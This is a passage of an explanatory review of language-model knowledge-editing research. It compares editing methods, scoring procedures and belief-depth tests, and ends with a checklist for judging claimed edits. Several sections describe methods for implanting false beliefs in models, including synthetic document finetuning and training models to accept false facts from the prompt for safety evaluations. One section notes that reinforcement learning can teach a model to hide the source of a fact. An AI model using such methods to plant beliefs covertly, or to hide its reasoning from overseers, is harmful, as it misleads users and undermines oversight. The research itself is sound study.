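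Larger models still answer few multi-step questions correctly after an edit. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) tested editing methods on Qwen3-32B with MQuAKE-CF. Without written reasoning, the model answered 11.7% of the multi-step questions correctly after ROME, 12.8% after MEMIT and 17.6% after AlphaEdit. With written reasoning, the figures fell to 7.4%, 11.9% and 14.2%.

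In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much better results by asking two-step questions in an ordinary chat. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 5 for how well it agreed with the new fact, and they converted the ratings to a 100-point scale.

| Model | No edit | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
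| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

With ROME in Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% of replies received the full 5 points and 24.2% received none, so partial credit does not explain these scores. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model succeeds by combining facts it can already recall. For example, the edit places the Space Needle in Paris, and the model already knows that the river in Paris is the Seine. Once it has written "Paris", it only has to answer an ordinary question about Paris. In Qwen3.5-9B, 81.3% of the correct replies took the steps in this order. MEMIT's score also rose with the general ability of the model, from 47 in a model with half a billion parameters to about 60 in Qwen3.5-9B, though four models provide only weak evidence of a trend.

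These results are hard to reconcile with those of Gao and colleagues, who also let the model reason. One likely cause is the number of edits, because they inserted all the facts of a dataset into one model, and ROME does badly in that setting. When Qwen3-32B reasoned first, it gave the new answer to only 24.7% of the direct questions about ROME's edits, so many of the edited facts were unavailable even before the second step.

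### When the model writes its own answer

Many papers on editing score answers by teacher forcing, in which the scorer supplies the correct earlier tokens before the model predicts each new one. With $x$ for the question, $t_i$ for the tokens of the correct answer and $\hat y_i$ for the model's predictions, the two procedures are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{teacher forcing:}\quad & \hat y_i = \arg\max_w\, p(w \mid x,\, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\\ \text{free generation:}\quad & \hat y_i = \arg\max_w\, p(w \mid x,\, \hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_{i-1})\end{aligned}$$

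One edit by Yang and colleagues concerns the photographer Grete Stern, who was married to Horacio Coppola. Suppose the tokeniser splits his name into "Hor", "acio", "Copp" and "ola", and the edited model would begin its answer with "Walter". Under teacher forcing, the first token is marked wrong, but the model is then given the correct token, "Hor", and continues with "acio". If it also gets the last two tokens right, the answer scores 75%, even though the model would not have named Coppola on its own.

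The usual procedure also scores only as many tokens as the correct answer contains, so the score doesn't change if the model goes on to name a second husband. Yang and colleagues compared this procedure with one closer to normal use. In the second procedure, the model receives instructions along with the question, generates freely and stops by itself, and a language model judges the complete answer. Besides zsRE and CounterFact, they used QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and tested only those that the unedited model got wrong. The table shows the results for single edits to Llama-3-8B.

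| Editor | QAEdit, usual scoring | QAEdit, realistic scoring | CounterFact, usual scoring | CounterFact, realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 56.0 | 100.0 | 91.6 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 99.9 | 87.7 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 99.8 | 88.2 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 80.7 | 21.2 |

GRACE and WISE keep the original weights and store edits in added parameters. Both methods performed poorly, mainly because the model gave the right answer and then continued with false information.

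Yang and colleagues emphasise that editors averaged 38.5% on QAEdit in Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. GRACE and WISE account for much of this gap. Across the three models, the average on QAEdit is 38.9% with these two editors and 56.4% without them. The drop is still large for the other editors, even though they are tested on the same question that was used for the edit. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the earlier overestimate to teacher forcing and the cut-off. Adding instructions to the question mattered less for most editors. With everything else unchanged, it lowered ROME's score in Llama-3-8B from 98.5% to 93.0%, but GRACE's from 99.8% to 41.2%.

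A longer answer gives the model more chances to return to the old fact. Gao and colleagues also tested realistic updates, such as a new chief executive, using the FictBio set. After ROME's edits, Qwen3-32B gave the new answer to 90.3% of direct questions when it answered immediately and to 5.3% when it reasoned first. With AlphaEdit, reasoning first lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 17.5%. In one reasoning trace, a model trained by their own method began with the inserted fact that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, then labeled it fictional and returned to what it had learned before.

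### Depth of belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether inserted facts survive when a doubtful user asks about them again, as part of a broader measure called belief depth. A model believes a fact deeply, in their sense, if it uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it under pressure, and represents it internally the same way it represents true statements.

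They inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were false reports of recent events, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson had rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. Others were subtle technical errors or obvious falsehoods, such as a law of gravity with an inverse cube. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world where it is true, and then compared three methods:

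1. For prompting, a language model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and they kept the most effective.
2. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single claims and inserted each one as an edit.
3. For synthetic document finetuning, a language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that assume the fact. They trained the model on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

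Finetuning takes far more data than the other two methods. At about 500 tokens per document, it uses 20 million tokens per fact, and generating them cost about 80 dollars.

One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the facts generalized, Slocum and colleagues asked the models for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. Another language model judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded unclear replies. With both prompting and finetuning, the false facts affected replies to such tasks, though less reliably when the facts were obviously false. AlphaEdit often inserted one aspect of a fact without the rest.

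Only facts inserted by finetuning held up well under pressure. In one test, the model was told that its training had included something false and was asked to reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the fact for four turns. The finetuned models usually kept to the inserted fact and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, while the prompted models often gave it up. In finetuned versions of Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking did not consistently weaken the inserted facts.

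Obvious falsehoods were less stable. The model with the altered law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

To study internal representations, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate true from false statements about general knowledge and applied it to the inserted facts. When facts were inserted by prompting or finetuning, the probe mostly classified the false version as true and the true version as false. In a stricter test, they inserted 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B, trained probes specifically to detect the inserted falsehoods, and tested each probe on a fact it had not seen. These probes detected most of the falsehoods. The exceptions were inserted by finetuning and concerned recent events. They included all the falsehoods about events after the model's training data ended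 and three of the five about events before then. A probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact, because synthetic documents may leave other traces, such as an unusual number of words expressing surprise.

The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method links one subject to one object and has no natural way to insert several paragraphs. Slocum and colleagues tried many rewordings of each claim, without consistent gains. They also found that long sentences work badly because the activation at the subject's last token then contains information about all the preceding words. Their results show that AlphaEdit is a poor way to insert a complex story, but are weaker evidence of how well it inserts short facts such as a tower's location.

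Finetuning on paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents gave similar results on direct questions but worse ones on indirect tasks, so the variety of the documents seems to extend the fact's reach. The fact's initial plausibility, measured by the probability the unedited model assigned to it, explained about 60% of the differences in success on most tests.

Finetuning can also extend a fact too far. Models trained only on synthetic documents sometimes mentioned the inserted fact when answering distantly related questions. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced this, as did starting every synthetic document with the same marker, which teaches the model to bring up the topic mainly when the marker is present.

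### False facts stated in the prompt

Training a separate model for every fact takes a lot of compute. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model to accept any fact that appears in a special field of the system prompt. They want such models for safety evaluations in which the model must hold a false belief about its situation. Each training example had a fact in this field, followed by a synthetic document written as if the fact were true. They tested the model on facts that were not in the training data.

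A reply counted as belief only if it relied on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 0.09 without training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. On questions about implications and rough estimates, the model did nearly as well as models trained on the individual facts, except for events after its training data ended. It gave in more readily when a user said twice that reliable sources contradicted it.

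Sutradhar and Roger also converted activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely. When the prompt gave the original model a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up much more often than when it didn't. In the trained model, these words came up at similar rates for false and true facts.

They then used reinforcement learning to penalise replies that named the prompt as the source. This raised the scores, but they note that a model can also learn to hide the source without treating the fact as any more true. Results on the larger Qwen3.6-27B raise doubts about the method's prospects. With 1,000 or more training facts, the model acted on about 90% of the facts, but at most 20% of its replies did so without citing the prompt.

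### One loss, many possible models

Ye and colleagues offer a general reason why edits reach so unevenly. In its simplest form, an editor's loss depends on one prompt $x$ and one new object $o^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(o^* \mid x)$$

If two sets of weights give the same prediction for $x$, their losses are equal, however much they differ on another prompt $z$. Suppose three edited models all place the Space Needle in Paris. Asked for its country, the first answers "France", the second "the United States" and the third "Paris". The loss is the same for all three, so minimizing it does not favor the first. Statisticians say that the data do not identify the model. ROME narrows the choice a little by using random prefixes and penalizing changes to what the subject is, but neither specifies which country the model should name.

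A finite set of training texts does not determine what a model does with a new prompt. This does not limit how far an edit can reach, because the same is true of ordinary training, which produces models that generalise well. It implies only that the reach also depends on other things, such as the original weights, the choice of layer and the optimiser.

Ye and colleagues asked models edited with MEMIT about a different property of the edited subject. The new object was more probable than the correct answer in 2% to 6% of cases before the edit and in 70% to 75% after it. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris might also name "Paris" as the tower's architect. When they asked for the same property of another subject, the rate rose from 10–16% to 18–21%. The models seem to have learned to produce the new object whenever the subject appears, which lowers the loss just as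 well as the intended change.

Part of the cause was a setting that later editing methods took from ROME and MEMIT. The search for the new vector uses a step size of 0.5, which makes the vector so long that its length is outside the normal range even after the implementation shortens it. With a step size of 0.01, the vectors looked normal and the new object appeared less often where it didn't belong. In Llama-3.1-8B, this change alone worked better on every measure than MEMIT-LTI, a version of MEMIT that adds several constraints to prevent the same problem.

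### When the right consequence is undefined

Some poor scores may result from flaws in the test. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) criticises the usual comparison of editing with belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational person should change their beliefs on learning something new. One of the twelve open problems it lists is that some edits have many unknown consequences.

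Suppose a model treats three statements as true: the Space Needle was the landmark of the 1962 World's Fair, that fair took place in Seattle, and a fair's landmark stands in the host city. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris contradicts the three together. To be consistent, the model must give up at least one of them, but logic doesn't determine which. The fair might have been in Paris, or someone might have moved the tower afterwards. A test that accepts only one of these answers measures whether the model agrees with the test's designers.

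One chain in MQuAKE-CF makes James Watt, the eighteenth-century engineer, the creator of the film *WALL-E* and moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question is where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters, and the expected answer is Beijing. But it is far from clear that a James Watt who made animated films would have worked for a university. Slocum and colleagues reduced this kind of ambiguity by describing the altered world in detail. For example, a description of a world where gravity follows an inverse-cube law can specify whether the year is still the same length.

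The objection is a reason to discount failures on questions like the one about *WALL-E*, and some failures of logical generalisation for invented facts. But it still counts as a failure when a model places the Space Needle in both Paris and the United States, gives a different answer when the question uses another name for the subject, or names "Paris" as an architect. The objection also doesn't justify the low scores on free-form answers to the original question.

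Real changes are the clearest test because their consequences are defined by what happens in the world. FictBio's updates are realistic, although the new people in them are fictional. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B correctly answered 3.0% of the multi-step questions after editing with ROME and 4.3% after AlphaEdit. Fine-tuning on reworded questions about the same facts reached 86.5%. Undefined consequences therefore cannot be the main reason ROME and AlphaEdit did poorly on FictBio.

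### Training on background stories

Gao and colleagues widen the reach of a fact by including questions about its consequences in the training. They proceed in four steps:

1. A language model writes a background story that explains the change and connects it with older facts.
2. The model that is to learn the fact writes questions that nobody can answer without it, such as the slogan of the company that a new chief executive leads.
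3. A copy of the model, the teacher, answers these questions with the story in its prompt.
4. The model itself, the student, learns to give the same answers, mostly without seeing the story.

With $c$ for the story, $q$ for a question and $r$ for a response, training minimises

$$D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(r \mid c, q)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{student}}(r \mid q)\big)$$

Training changes only a small set of added low-rank weights. The loss covers more prompts, so by the identifiability argument, fewer unwanted models can satisfy it. The table shows accuracy on multi-step questions in Qwen3-32B. Both training methods use the same teacher and student and train only on final answers, but direct training uses only questions about the new facts themselves.

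| Method | FictBio, immediate answer | FictBio, with reasoning | MQuAKE-CF, immediate answer | MQuAKE-CF, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 4.3 | 3.6 | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Training on direct questions | 88.7 | 92.0 | 36.0 | 41.8 |
| Training on multi-step questions | 93.8 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 43.6 |

For realistic updates, training on direct questions was nearly enough, except when a question required two or three new facts at once. On those questions, the model scored 99.0 with reasoning after training on multi-step questions and 84.4 after training on direct ones. For the invented facts of MQuAKE-CF, multi-step training made a large difference only when the model answered immediately. When it reasoned first, it often returned to its older knowledge. Training on the teacher's full reasoning instead of its final answers raised the model's score with reasoning to 83.0.

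When Gao and colleagues replaced the stories with bare facts, scores fell on both direct and multi-step questions. Without the stories, the teacher's reasoning included remarks that the user wanted it to accept a claim that conflicted with reality, and the student learned to treat the fact as a temporary assumption.

Part of the improvement comes from training on the kind of question used in the test. Rewording the test questions hardly changed the scores, but the model might still fail to use a fact in other ways, such as when writing code or defending the fact in an argument. Gao and colleagues also saw the model occasionally apply new facts where they did not belong. On MQuAKE-CF, accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 96.5% to between 83% and 92%, depending on the type of training and whether the model reasoned.

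### A checklist for judging a claimed edit

- Check that the model wrote its answers freely, without the correct earlier tokens, and that the scoring covered everything it wrote.
- Find out how many edits the model contained during the test. Results for one edit per model say little about thousands.
- Compare the edited model with the unedited one, and with the unedited model when the new fact is in the prompt.
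- Ask about other properties of the same subject, and look for the new object where it doesn't belong.
- Use other names for the subject, and descriptions that never mention its name.
- For multi-step questions, test each fact separately as well, and compare immediate answers with reasoned ones.
- Prefer real changes. If the fact is invented, use only consequences that hold on any sensible reading, or describe the altered world first.
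- If the method trained on questions about consequences, test the fact in a different kind of task, such as planning or coding.
- Have someone dispute the fact over several turns, and check whether the model defends established facts equally well.
- Read replies to unrelated prompts to see whether the model brings up the new fact uninvited.
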